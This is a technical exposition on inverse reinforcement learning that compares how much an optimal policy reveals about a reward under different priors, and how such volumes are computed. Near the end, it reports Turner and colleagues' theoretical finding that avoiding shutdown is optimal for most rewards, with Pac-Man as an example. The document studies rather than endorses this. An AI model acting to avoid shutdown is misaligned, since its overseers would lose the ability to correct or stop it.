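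Redundant features have the same effect but are harder to notice. Suppose the observer describes the stay-or-move rewards with four features, one for each state and action, and accidentally includes the feature for b twice. The reward b is then the sum of two weights, so with an isotropic Gaussian prior on the weights it has twice the variance of the other rewards, and the fraction for move-move rises to 30.9%. A hundred copies would raise it to 44.4%, as the tenfold change of scale did. The features can express the same set of rewards in every case. Measuring weights in a ball, as Larian and colleagues do, therefore makes the result depend on how the designer chose and scaled the features.

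The observer must also decide whether rewards can depend on the action. Ramachandran and Amir let them depend only on the state, because typical data contain little information about the value of actions and because they want to avoid overfitting. With state-only rewards, stay-move and move-stay in the stay-or-move example each have a fraction of 1/2, so observing either gives 1 bit. The other two policies have a fraction of zero. Lazzati and Metelli use the zero area of move-move in this environment to show that a uniform prior on state-only rewards treats policies unequally.

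With a separate reward for each action, the same observation gave 1.81 bits. The state-only observer doesn't necessarily end up knowing less, because it assumed from the start that a = b and c = d, which removed two of the four dimensions. The fraction measures only what the behaviour adds to that assumption.

### Changing coordinates and changing the prior

Mutual information doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the reward, but differential entropy, the usual extension of entropy to continuous quantities, does. For a uniform distribution, differential entropy is the logarithm of the volume. If four rewards each range from −1 to 1, the volume is 16 and the entropy is 4 bits, while if they each range from 0 to 1/2, the entropy is −4 bits. Multiplying all four rewards by ten adds 4 log₂ 10, or about 13.3 bits, although it doesn't change what is known about them. *Information-Theoretic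 Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that differential entropy isn't a meaningful measure of information by itself, because such a measure should be neither negative nor dependent on units.

The extra 13.3 bits appear both before and after the observation, so they cancel in the difference. A non-linear change of coordinates stretches some parts of reward space more than others, so the change in entropy for a single policy may depend on the coordinates, but the average over policies still doesn't. The general reason, given in *Estimating Mutual Information*, is that mutual information is built from a ratio of densities, and changing coordinates multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. According to *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023), mutual information is unchanged by any smooth reparametrisation of each variable separately, while differential entropy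 is unchanged by shifts, rotations and reflections but not by smooth reparametrisations in general.

But this invariance assumes that the observer converts the prior along with the coordinates, so that every cone keeps its probability when b is rewritten in new units. If the observer instead picks a new uniform prior in the new units, the beliefs change, and so do the fractions. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) proves the invariance and also warns that a prior that looks natural in one parametrisation may not look natural in another.

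The choice of prior can change the result completely. Turner and colleagues point out that the same action can have an optimality probability of 1 under one distribution of rewards and 0 under another. Less extreme priors can produce any positive fractions gᵢ that add up to 1. If a prior's fractions fᵢ are all positive, multiplying its density in each policy's cone by gᵢ/fᵢ gives a prior with fractions gᵢ. Lazzati and Metelli design a bounded region in which all deterministic policies have equal volumes.

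Some comparisons hold under every prior. If all the rewards that fit one observation also fit another, the first can't leave a larger fraction of rewards than the second. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* uses this to prove that a complete ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the best policy, since the ranking identifies the best policy and adds further constraints. This argument doesn't apply to two different optimal policies when each action has its own reward, because neither policy's cone of rewards contains the other's, so which one leaves more uncertainty depends on the prior.

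## How is the volume computed?

For the stay-or-move example, a page of algebra gives every policy's volume fraction exactly. With ten states and four actions, neither algebra nor simple sampling works well, because the fractions are too small and the dimension is too high. The best method depends mostly on the prior and the number of inequalities.

### Integrating over the cube

The cube from 0 to 1 is the most convenient choice for a uniform prior, because its volume is 1 and a reward drawn from it has probability x of being below x.

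Take move-move with any discount factor γ. The agent collects b and d alternately, so V(1) = (b + γd)/(1 − γ²) and V(2) = (d + γb)/(1 − γ²). Staying for one step is no improvement in either state if

a ≤ (b + γd)/(1 + γ) and c ≤ (d + γb)/(1 + γ)

Both right-hand sides are weighted averages of b and d, so they lie between 0 and 1. For given b and d, a is therefore low enough with a probability equal to the first average, and c with a probability equal to the second. These events are independent, so the probability of both is the product

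(b + γd)(d + γb)/(1 + γ)² = [(1 + γ²)bd + γ(b² + d²)]/(1 + γ)²

Over the cube, bd averages 1/4 and b² and d² each average 1/3. The fraction for move-move is therefore

[(1 + γ²)/4 + 2γ/3]/(1 + γ)²

For stay-move, the two conditions are a ≥ t, where t = (b + γd)/(1 + γ), and c ≤ γa + (1 − γ)d. The limit on c again lies between 0 and 1, so it equals the probability that c satisfies it. With b and d fixed, a can take any value from t to 1, which gives

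∫ₜ¹ [γa + (1 − γ)d] da = γ(1 − t²)/2 + (1 − γ)d(1 − t)

Averaging this over b and d gives the fraction for stay-move:

[1/4 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + γ³/6]/(1 + γ)²

Move-stay has the same fraction, because it is the same policy with the states renamed. The four fractions add up to 1, which leaves (1 − γ)(3 + 4γ)/(12(1 + γ)) for stay-stay. At γ = 0 all four are 1/4, since the agent then picks the larger of two rewards in each state.

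Part of this calculation carries over to any finite environment. The rewards of the chosen actions determine the values V, which set an upper limit on the reward of each untaken action u in state s, V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)V(s′). If the prior treats all rewards as independent, the probability that every untaken action's reward stays below its limit, given the rewards of the chosen actions, is a product of one factor per untaken action. The integral over all nm rewards therefore reduces to one over the n rewards of the chosen actions, for example from 40 dimensions to 10.

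The remaining integral is rarely as simple as the one for move-move. In stay-move, the upper limit on b is (1 + γ)a − γd, which can be negative or greater than 1. The calculation above avoided this by integrating over b last. In larger environments, some limits usually fall outside the cube whatever the order of integration, so the integrand has different formulas in different regions, and the number of regions grows quickly.

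### Changing variables to values and advantages

In the value-and-advantage coordinates of Metelli and colleagues, the feasible set has a simple shape. To measure its volume in the original coordinates, we need to know how much the change of variables scales volume.

For stay-move, the formula reads

- a = (1 − γ)V(1)
- d = V(2) − γV(1)
- b = V(1) − γV(2) + A(1, move)
- c = (1 − γ)V(2) + A(2, stay)

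Each advantage appears in only one reward, with a coefficient of 1, so the advantages don't stretch the volume. The stretching comes entirely from the rewards of the chosen actions, which are (I − γP_π)V. The stretching factor, or Jacobian, is therefore |det(I − γP_π)|, which Lazzati and Metelli prove for any deterministic policy. It equals 1 − γ for stay-move and move-stay, (1 − γ)² for stay-stay, and 1 − γ² for move-move.

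The new coordinates don't help much with the cube, because its walls become slanted, but they do help if the observer's prior is about values and advantages. Suppose the observer believes that the optimal value of each state lies between −C and C, that a wrong action lowers the value by at most D, and that all rewards meeting these conditions are equally likely. Every policy then gets the same box of values and advantages, with volume (2C)²D², so the fractions are proportional to the Jacobians and no integration is needed. The Jacobians add up to 4(1 − γ), which gives fractions of (1 − γ)/4 for stay-stay, (1 + γ)/4 for move-move and 1/4 for each of the other two. At γ = 0.5 these are 12.5%, 37.5%, 25% and 25%.

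In larger environments, the Jacobians of different policies can differ by many orders of magnitude. With ten states and γ = 0.9, a policy that stays put everywhere has a Jacobian of 0.1¹⁰, while one that cycles through all ten states has a Jacobian of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Lazzati and Metelli construct their region to cancel these differences, so that all deterministic policies have equal volumes. With n states, they divide the bound on the values by the nth root of the policy's Jacobian, so the product of the n value ranges cancels the Jacobian.

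### Orthant probabilities for a Gaussian prior

Under a Gaussian prior, the advantages are also jointly Gaussian, because each one is a weighted sum of rewards. The fraction for a policy is then the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero are all negative. This is called an orthant probability. With two variables whose correlation is ρ, it is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

To see why, we can rescale the plane so that the distribution is the same in all directions. Each condition then holds on half of the plane, and the lines perpendicular to the two boundaries meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge with angle π − arccos ρ, and dividing this angle by 2π gives the formula.

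The correlation comes straight from the coefficients of the two advantages. For stay-move at γ = 0.5 these are (−3/2, 1, 0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0, 1, −1/2), in the order a, b, c, d. With an isotropic prior, ρ is the inner product of these lists divided by the product of their lengths, which is 0.5/√(3.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.218. The fraction is then 28.5%, as before. For a general discount factor, the correlations are

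- stay-stay: −γ/(1 − γ + γ²)
- move-move: γ/(1 + γ + γ²)
- stay-move and move-stay: γ²/√(1 + γ² + γ⁴)

If the rewards have different standard deviations under the prior, multiplying each coefficient by its reward's standard deviation before taking the inner product gives the correct correlation.

For three inequalities, a similar formula gives the volume as 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of the three pairwise correlations divided by 4π. We can check it on a single state with four actions. Each pair of advantages has a correlation of 1/2, because both contain the chosen action's reward, so the formula gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. This is correct because each of the four actions is equally likely to be optimal. No general formula of this kind exists for four or more inequalities. Fitisone and Zhou instead cut the cone into pieces on which an infinite series for the volume converges. Ten states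 with four actions each produce 30 inequalities, and at that size numerical estimates are the realistic option.

### When the cube and the ball disagree

An isotropic Gaussian gives the same fractions as a ball, so the two sets of formulas allow an exact comparison of the cube with the ball.

| γ | Cube: stay-stay | Cube: move-move | Cube: each of the other two | Ball: stay-stay | Ball: move-move | Ball: each of the other two |
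|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 13.4% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.3% | 28.9% | 29.9% | 10.5% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 34.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| near 1 | 0% | 29.2% | 35.4% | 0% | 30.4% | 34.8% |

The limits for the cube as γ approaches 1 are exactly 7/24 for move-move and 17/48 for each of stay-move and move-stay.

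No entry differs by much more than one percentage point between the two priors. But at γ = 0.6, stay-move has a larger fraction than move-move under the cube (0.299 against 0.289) and a slightly smaller one under the ball (0.2977 against 0.2995).

The formulas show where this happens. In the cube, the fraction for stay-move minus the fraction for move-move is

γ(2γ − 1)(γ + 2)/(12(1 + γ)²)

which changes sign at exactly γ = 0.5. In the ball, the two fractions are equal when their correlations are, which reduces to γ² + γ = 1, or γ ≈ 0.618. The priors therefore disagree for every discount factor between 0.5 and 0.618. At γ = 0.6 the disagreement involves only 0.05 bits in the cube and 0.01 in the ball, so it would hardly matter to anyone using the result. It does mean that a close ranking of two policies may reflect the prior more than the environment.

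A gap this small is also hard to detect by sampling. An observer would need about 700,000 random rewards for the difference between 0.2977 and 0.2995 to be twice its standard error.

### Sampling rewards at random

The simplest general method is to draw rewards from the prior and count how often the policy is optimal. It works with any prior and needs no geometry. Testing draws takes little computation, because the observer works out the policy's inequalities once and then evaluates only n(m − 1) weighted sums for each one.

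If the true fraction is f, the estimate from N draws has a relative standard error of √((1 − f)/(fN)). For a fraction of 0.3, a relative error of 10% takes 233 draws, however many rewards there are. Most fractions are tiny, however, except in the smallest environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Their fractions add up to 1, so the average is about one in a million.

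For small f, the relative error is roughly 1/√(fN), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits. At one hit per million draws, getting them takes about 100 million draws. An observer who stopped at 100,000 draws would have a 91% chance of seeing no hits and could say only that the fraction is small. Each extra state multiplies the number of draws needed by four.

The upper limits from the integration method can reduce the number of draws needed. The observer draws only the rewards of the chosen actions, computes the values, and calculates the probability that every untaken action's reward is below its limit. The average of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the fraction, and its variance is never higher than that of counting hits. For move-move in the cube at γ = 0.5, the variance falls from 0.205 to 0.044, so the same precision takes 4.6 times fewer draws. With 30 untaken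 actions, though, each probability is a product of 30 factors, and a few draws with unusually high limits may dominate the average.

### Counting points on a grid

A regular grid can replace the random draws when there are only a few dimensions. For rewards built from two features, Larian and colleagues lay a dense grid over the unit disk of weights and report the share of grid points that satisfy every constraint. They repeat the calculation 100 times for each type and amount of feedback, with different random feedback each time, so the spread they report comes from the feedback, not the grid.

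With two features, the feasible weights form a wedge, and its angle divided by 360° gives the exact fraction without a grid. But a grid is easy to program and also works for regions with awkward shapes.

The computation needed for a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two features and 100 million for the four stay-or-move rewards. With 40 rewards, even two points along each axis would give about a trillion points.

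Another problem with coarse grids is that many points fall exactly on the faces of the cones. With 11 evenly spaced values for each stay-or-move reward and γ = 0.5, 4.6% of the points satisfy 2c = a + d. At these points, stay-stay and stay-move do equally well from state 2, so a program that accepts ties can count the same point for both policies, and the fractions then add up to more than 1. Random draws from a continuous prior avoid this because ties have probability zero.

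### Cutting the region into simplices

A feasible set inside a cube or a simplex is a polytope, so general methods for polytopes can compute its volume. The classical one is triangulation, which cuts the polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and adds up their volumes, each computed from a determinant.

Take stay-move at γ = 0.5 with the simplex prior. The conditions 2b + d ≤ 3a and 2c ≤ a + d leave a region with six corners. In the order a, b, c, d, three of them have c = 0:

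- (1, 0, 0, 0)
- (2/5, 3/5, 0, 0)
- (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4)

The other three have 2c = a + d:

- (2/3, 0, 1/3, 0)
- (1/3, 1/2, 1/6, 0)
- (1/6, 0, 1/3, 1/2)

The region is a lopsided triangular prism, which splits into three tetrahedra. Each tetrahedron's share of the simplex is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix whose rows are its four corners. The three shares are 3/20, 1/20 and 1/12, which add up to 17/60, or 28.3%, the figure given earlier for the simplex.

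Triangulation is exact but quickly becomes impractical. With 40 rewards, the cube alone needs more than 10²⁶ simplices if their corners are all corners of the cube, and that is before any inequality cuts it. (The bound follows from the largest possible determinant of a matrix of zeros and ones.)

### Why exact volume is hard

A cleverer exact method is unlikely to avoid this growth in general. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The problem remains #P-hard even for a cube cut by a single flat boundary, according to *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026).

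That case is trivial for feasible sets, because every inequality for an optimal policy has a boundary through the origin, and such a boundary always divides a cube centred on the origin into equal halves. The difficulty comes from combining many inequalities. The hardness of the general problem makes an efficient exact method for all polytopes unlikely, but it doesn't by itself prove that the volumes of feasible sets are hard to compute.

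Approximating the volume is easier than computing it exactly, but mostly for algorithms that use randomness. Gunluk gives an efficient deterministic approximation algorithm for a cube cut by a fixed number of constraints whose left-hand sides never decrease as any coordinate increases. Move-move fits after replacing b and d by 1 − b and 1 − d, which makes all the coefficients non-negative. Stay-move doesn't, because a higher d makes moving out of state 1 more attractive and staying in state 2 less attractive, so d has opposite signs in the two inequalities even if we replace it by 1 − d. The algorithm's running time also grows very fast with the number of constraints, and a feasible set has n(m − 1) of them.

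*Exact Volumes of Semi-Algebraic Convex Bodies* (2026) gives another method, which computes the volume of convex bodies bounded by concave polynomials to any desired precision. A cone inside a ball is such a body, since the cone's faces are linear and the ball's boundary is quadratic. But polytopes also belong to this class, so the hardness result still applies.

### Random walks

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan found an efficient randomised method in 1989. As *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) explains, it uses a sequence of convex bodies in which consecutive bodies have similar volumes. Random samples are used to estimate the ratio between each pair of consecutive volumes. The first body's volume is known, so these ratios together give the volume of the final body.

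To compute the volume of a feasible set, we can start with the whole prior, add the inequalities one at a time, and multiply together the fraction of the remaining volume that each one keeps. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0. In each state, the chosen action beats the first alternative with probability 1/2. Given that, it beats the second with probability 2/3, and given both, it beats the third with probability 3/4. The product is 1/4 per state and about one in a million over ten states, although none of the individual ratios is below 1/2. Estimating the product to within about 10% takes about 1,800 samples for each of the 30 ratios, or 55,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

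The samples for each ratio must come from the region that satisfies all the earlier inequalities, and by the end this region is tiny. A random walk can draw these samples while staying inside the region. In hit-and-run sampling, each step picks a random direction from the current point, finds where the line in that direction leaves the region, and jumps to a random point on the segment inside. After enough steps, the walk's position is almost independent of where it started and close to uniform over the region. For a Gaussian prior, each jump is instead a draw from the Gaussian restricted to the segment.

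Research on how many steps are enough usually counts membership queries, which test whether a point lies in the body. According to *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020), the 1989 algorithm needed about N²³ queries in N dimensions, and later algorithms reduced this to N⁵ in 1997 and N⁴ in 2003. *Gaussian Cooling and O\*(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) reduced it to N³, but only for bodies that are already well-rounded, meaning that they contain a ball of radius 1 and lie mostly within a radius of about √N. All these figures leave out logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the relative error.

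A feasible set may be long and thin, so it usually needs stretching into a rounder shape first. Jia and colleagues linked the amount of computation this step takes to the KLS constant, which measures how narrow a bottleneck a convex body can have once it has been rescaled to have the same spread in every direction. A narrow bottleneck slows the walk because the walk rarely crosses it. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that this constant stays bounded however many dimensions there are. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, October 2026) proves this, and ChatGPT found most of the proofs.

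With the constant bounded, the general query count given in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (2026) becomes about N^3.5 + N³/ε², where the first term is for the rounding. (The 2020 version of Jia and colleagues' paper implied N³ for the rounding, but *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (2026) also cites N^3.5 for their later version.) For 40 rewards and a 10% error, the formula gives about 7 million queries, compared with 100 million draws for plain sampling, but it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could easily erase this advantage. The random walk is clearly better for 20 states and 80 rewards, where the formula gives about 56 million queries and plain sampling would need about 10¹⁴ draws.

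Sampling can only get so much faster. Once a walk has produced its first random point, each further point takes about N² queries, according to *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026). *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that uniform sampling needs nearly N² queries in the worst case if membership queries are the only source of information. An observer who knows the inequalities has more information, but Gunluk notes that the known efficient algorithms for explicit polytopes are essentially the same random walks.

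Under a ball or an isotropic Gaussian, a feasible set's volume can be computed from just its cross-section perpendicular to the shaping directions, which reduces the problem from 40 dimensions to 30. The cube doesn't allow this shortcut, because its extent in the shaping directions varies from point to point. The open-source package volesti, for R and C++, implements random-walk volume algorithms, so an observer who can write down the inequalities doesn't have to program the walk.

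## Do all optimal policies leave the same uncertainty?

Some optimal policies leave much more uncertainty than others. With a uniform prior on the cube and γ = 0.9 in the stay-or-move example, 34% of the prior's rewards remain possible after the observer sees the agent follow stay-move, compared with 2.9% after stay-stay. Researchers disagree about whether a gap like this is a defect of the prior or useful information about what agents are likely to do.

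### Why staying put is rarely optimal

Under stay-stay, the agent must be content to stay in whichever state it starts. Staying in state 1 earns a at every step, while moving once earns b and then c at every later step. Staying is at least as good if a ≥ (1 − γ)b + γc. The condition for state 2 is c ≥ (1 − γ)d + γa. Together these give

(1 − γ)(b − c) ≤ a − c ≤ (1 − γ)(a − d)

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stay-stay is optimal, then a and c can differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9. Suppose instead that a = 1 and c = 0.8. Staying in state 2 is worth 8, but moving to state 1 and staying there is worth at least 9, even if the move itself earns nothing. The agent gives up reward only during the move and earns more at every later step, so a more patient agent will move for a smaller difference. In the limit as γ approaches 1, stay-stay is optimal only if a = c, and the set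 of such rewards has zero volume.

A very patient agent in effect chooses among three loops. It can stay in state 1 and earn reward a at each step, stay in state 2 and earn c, or alternate between the states and earn (b + d)/2 on average. Alternating is best 29.2% of the time and each of the other loops 35.4%, because an average of two rewards is less often extreme than a single reward.

The table converts the cube's fractions into bits. The last column weights each policy's information by the probability of seeing that policy.

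| γ | stay-stay | move-move | stay-move or move-stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 5.11 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| near 1 | no limit | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.58 |

Stay-stay becomes more informative as the agent becomes more patient, but also so rare that it adds little to the average, only 0.15 of the 1.72 bits at γ = 0.9. The observer learns less on average from a patient agent because its behaviour is easier to predict. Near γ = 1 only three policies remain likely, and three equally likely policies would give log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

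The volumes are more unequal when rewards depend only on the state. At every positive discount factor, stay-move and move-stay then each get half the volume, and the other two policies get none.

### Is the cube biased?

Lazzati and Metelli see unequal volumes as a fault in the prior. They prove that the cube has this fault using the earlier example of an agent that can stay in state 1 or move permanently to state 2, where it has two actions. The cube's volume is 16 and there are four policies, so equal shares would be 4 each, but the volume described earlier is 8/3.

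The other three shares show where the inequality comes from. As γ approaches 1, a policy that stays in state 1 is optimal when staying has the highest reward and the rewards for the two actions in state 2 are in a particular order, which has probability 1/6. A policy that moves is optimal when the action it takes in state 2 has the highest reward, which has probability 1/3. Observing a policy that stays therefore gives 2.58 bits, while observing one that moves gives 1.58.

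An observer with this prior expects an optimal agent to move two times out of three. Ramachandran and Amir recommended the cube for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, but Lazzati and Metelli object that this expectation amounts to prior knowledge the observer doesn't have. They think a truly uninformative prior would make every deterministic policy equally likely.

A policy's volume in the cube depends on where its actions lead, not on which actions they are. Lazzati and Metelli show this by supposing that the transition probabilities are also unknown and uniformly distributed. For any two deterministic policies, swapping the consequences of their chosen actions in every state produces an equally probable environment in which the policies' volumes are swapped. Their volumes are therefore equal when averaged over all environments, and the inequality appears only once the observer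 knows where the actions lead.

### Making the volumes equal

To remove the inequality in a known environment, Lazzati and Metelli put bounds on values and advantages instead of rewards. Their region contains every reward whose optimal policy π has values between −C₁k_π and C₁k_π and advantages no lower than −C₂. The constants C₁ and C₂ are the same for all policies, and k_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/n).

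The proof that all deterministic policies get equal volumes is short. Rewards in the region that make π optimal correspond one-to-one to a box of values and advantages (apart from ties, which have no volume). The box has n sides of length 2C₁k_π for the values and n(m − 1) sides of length C₂ for the advantages. Converting back to rewards multiplies its volume by the Jacobian |det(I − γP_π)|, which equals k_π^(−n). The volume is therefore

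k_π^(−n) × (2C₁k_π)ⁿ × C₂^(n(m−1)) = (2C₁)ⁿ × C₂^(n(m−1))

Each of the mⁿ policies is optimal for the same fraction of rewards by volume, 1/mⁿ, so observing any of them gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the reward. In the stay-or-move example, this is 2 bits for every policy at every discount factor.

Stay-stay reaches its quarter of the volume by including many strange rewards. At γ = 0.9, k is 10 for stay-stay, 3.16 for stay-move and move-stay, and 2.29 for move-move, so the region allows much more extreme values for stay-stay than for the others. For example, near one corner of stay-stay's box, state 1 is worth 10C₁ and state 2 is worth −10C₁. The agent gets a reward of about C₁ per step in state 1 and about −C₁ per step in state 2, but it stays in state 2 because the reward for leaving is −19C₁ or lower.

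In this example, the region is much larger than the cube, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the two as close in size. Their theorem guarantees that the region contains the cube if C₁ and C₂ are at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9. With both constants at 19, the region has 19⁴ = 130,321 times the volume of the cube, and some of its rewards come close to 361 or −380. Smaller constants might be enough here, but with both at 19, nearly all of the prior lies on rewards outside the cube.

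### The average reward

Lazzati and Metelli want such a prior in order to choose a policy for a new environment when many rewards fit the old behaviour. They prefer to minimise the loss averaged over all of these rewards, rather than pick one and hope that it is right, or guard against the worst. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is optimal for the average reward, called the centroid.

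Computing a centroid usually takes sampling, but their region has a simple formula for it. Suppose the agent visits every state. The values range symmetrically around zero, so they average zero, and each untaken action's advantage averages −C₂/2. Putting these averages into the value-and-advantage formula gives a reward of 0 for every demonstrated action and −C₂/2 for every other action. After shifting and rescaling, demonstrated actions get 1 and the others get 0. For stay-move, this gives the centroid a = d = 1 and b = c = 0.

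In a state the agent never visits, each of the m actions is equally likely to be the one it would have taken. Every action there gets a reward of 1/m.

To compute this centroid, the learner needs only a list of the states the agent visited and what it did in each. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the list is complete with probability 1 − δ after ln(K/δ)/p trajectories, where K is the number of states the agent visits and p is the chance that a single trajectory includes the least likely of them. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. If K = 10 and p = 5%, 106 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence.

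The cube from 0 to 1 gives a different average reward. At γ = 0.5, the rewards in the cube that make stay-move optimal average a = 0.75, b = 0.40, c = 0.32 and d = 0.52. Under this average reward, moving out of state 1 once lowers the agent's discounted return by 0.46, and staying in state 2 once lowers it by 0.32. Under the centroid of the equal-volume region, each mistake lowers it by 1. That region has the same bound C₂ for every advantage, so an observer who uses it assumes that all mistakes lower the return equally on average.

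The drawback of the simple centroid is that, without further constraints, inferring a reward with it gives the same result as copying the agent if the agent visited every state. The learner can then earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step by repeating the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is optimal in every environment with the same states and actions, even if the actions have different effects. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, they reverse the directions of the arrow actions, and the learner still tries to replay the actions it saw.

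Constraints make a difference, but they don't always help. Suppose the observed policy is stay-move and "stay" is then blocked in state 1. A learner that uses the centroid moves back and forth, collecting d = 1 on every second step. Of the two stay-move agents compared at the start, this is right for the one with c = −1 but wrong for the one with c = 0.9. The learner can't tell which of them it has observed by averaging over the feasible set.

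This result depends little on the equal volumes. If the observer has seen the agent's choice in every state, only one policy's cone matters, and multiplying the prior's density by a constant across that cone doesn't change the average inside it. Lazzati and Metelli also compute the centroid for a prior that weights policies unequally, and it changes only in the unvisited states. The ones and zeros come from the symmetric bounds on the values and the common bound on the advantages.

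### A different prior for every environment

The equal-volume region depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so an observer who used it to define a prior would need a new prior for each building in which they watched an agent. This is odd for a belief about an agent, because someone's tastes don't normally depend on which building an observer finds them in. To combine observations from two buildings by Bayes' rule, the observer would first have to choose one prior for both.

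Lazzati and Metelli anticipate this complaint. They say they don't assume the agent's reward was drawn from the prior, and use the prior only as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy. This is a reasonable defence of the centroid, but it means that 1/mⁿ is not anyone's probability of seeing a policy, and that n log₂ m bits no longer measures what an observer has learned.

Lazzati and Metelli show with a second example that a prior with equal volumes in one environment can also have unequal volumes in another. State 1 has two actions, with rewards x and y, and state 2 has one action, with reward z. Every action keeps the agent in its current state. In the equal-volume region for this environment, each action in state 1 is optimal with probability 1/2.

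Now change the environment so that the second action leads to state 2. As γ approaches 1, the first action is optimal if x ≥ z. Let C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2:

- In half of the region, x is greater than y. Then x and z are both uniform between −1 and 1, so x is greater than z half the time.
- In the other half, y is greater than x. Then y is uniform between −1 and 1 and x can be as much as 2 below it, so x is greater than z only one time in six.

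The total is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so the second action is now twice as likely to be optimal as the first. The probabilities are unequal for every choice of C₂, and the gap widens as C₂ grows.

### Unequal volumes as a forecast

Turner and colleagues use the forecast that Lazzati and Metelli want to remove. They prove that actions that keep more options open tend to have a higher optimality probability, which is the chance of being optimal for a randomly drawn reward.

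The proof uses symmetry. Suppose that an agent can go left or right, and that the right side of the environment contains a copy of everything on the left, plus more. For any reward function under which left is strictly better, we can swap the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right. The right then offers everything the left used to offer, while the left offers only what the copy used to offer, so right is strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left is paired with its own reward function that favours right. Left therefore can't be optimal for more permutations of a reward than right is.

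The same argument works in the environment that Lazzati and Metelli use against the cube. Swapping the reward for staying in state 1 with the reward for the first action in state 2 turns every case where staying is best into one where moving is best. When the second action in state 2 has the highest reward, moving is best both before and after the swap. These extra cases make moving optimal two times out of three.

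The argument extends beyond the cube to any prior that draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution. Swapping rewards leaves such a prior unchanged, so left can't have a higher optimality probability than right. For other priors, the theorem guarantees only that, among all the versions of the prior produced by permuting the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this counts every permutation equally, although some may be much more likely in practice. They also note that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward, so their choice isn't arbitrary.

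Their main application is to shutdown. When an agent maximises its average reward, only where it ends up matters. If shutdown is a single inescapable state and there are many other places to end up, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most permutations of a reward. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive gives access to thousands of possible loops.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use unequal volumes to score individual policies. To compute the score, often called coherence, they take the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward at random and then choosing a policy that is optimal (or nearly optimal) for it. They divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one uniformly at random from all policies.

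For exactly optimal policies, the score is the volume fraction f times the number of policies, mⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(score) = n log₂ m − log₂(1/f)

The last term is the information that the policy gives about the reward. A policy with a high score therefore reveals little about what the agent wants. With the cube and γ = 0.9, the scores are 0.12 for stay-stay, 1.17 for move-move and 1.36 for each of the other two. With an equal-volume prior, every policy would score 1.

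### Estimating coherence with a classifier

Most fractions are too small to estimate by drawing rewards and counting hits, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier. They generate half of the training policies from random rewards and draw the other half directly, and the classifier learns to estimate the probability p that a policy came from a random reward. By Bayes' rule, the score is p/(1 − p). If p is 0.8, for instance, the policy is four times as likely to come from a random reward as from a direct draw.

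Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. All transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that kept the agent in that state. Rewards were sparse, with only a random number of transitions having a reward. They solved half of the environments for optimal policies and assigned random policies to the rest.

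The best predictor was whether the policy took self-loops, followed by how many states it could reach next, and then how far it travelled before entering a loop. Policies that looked optimal took fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

The importance of self-loops fits the stay-or-move example, where staying put everywhere is the rare policy. A policy drawn directly stays put in at least 2.5 of the 10 states on average, because at least one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop. A patient optimal agent has little reason to stop in so many states. But the result depends on the environments. If every transition probability were random and uniform, Lazzati and Metelli's swapping argument would apply, and the list of chosen actions alone would give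 a classifier no information.

The classifier's score is also an average over many policies and environments rather than the volume fraction of a particular policy. A classifier whose only input is the number of self-loops must give the same score to every policy with that number, even if one policy is optimal for a hundred times as many rewards as another.

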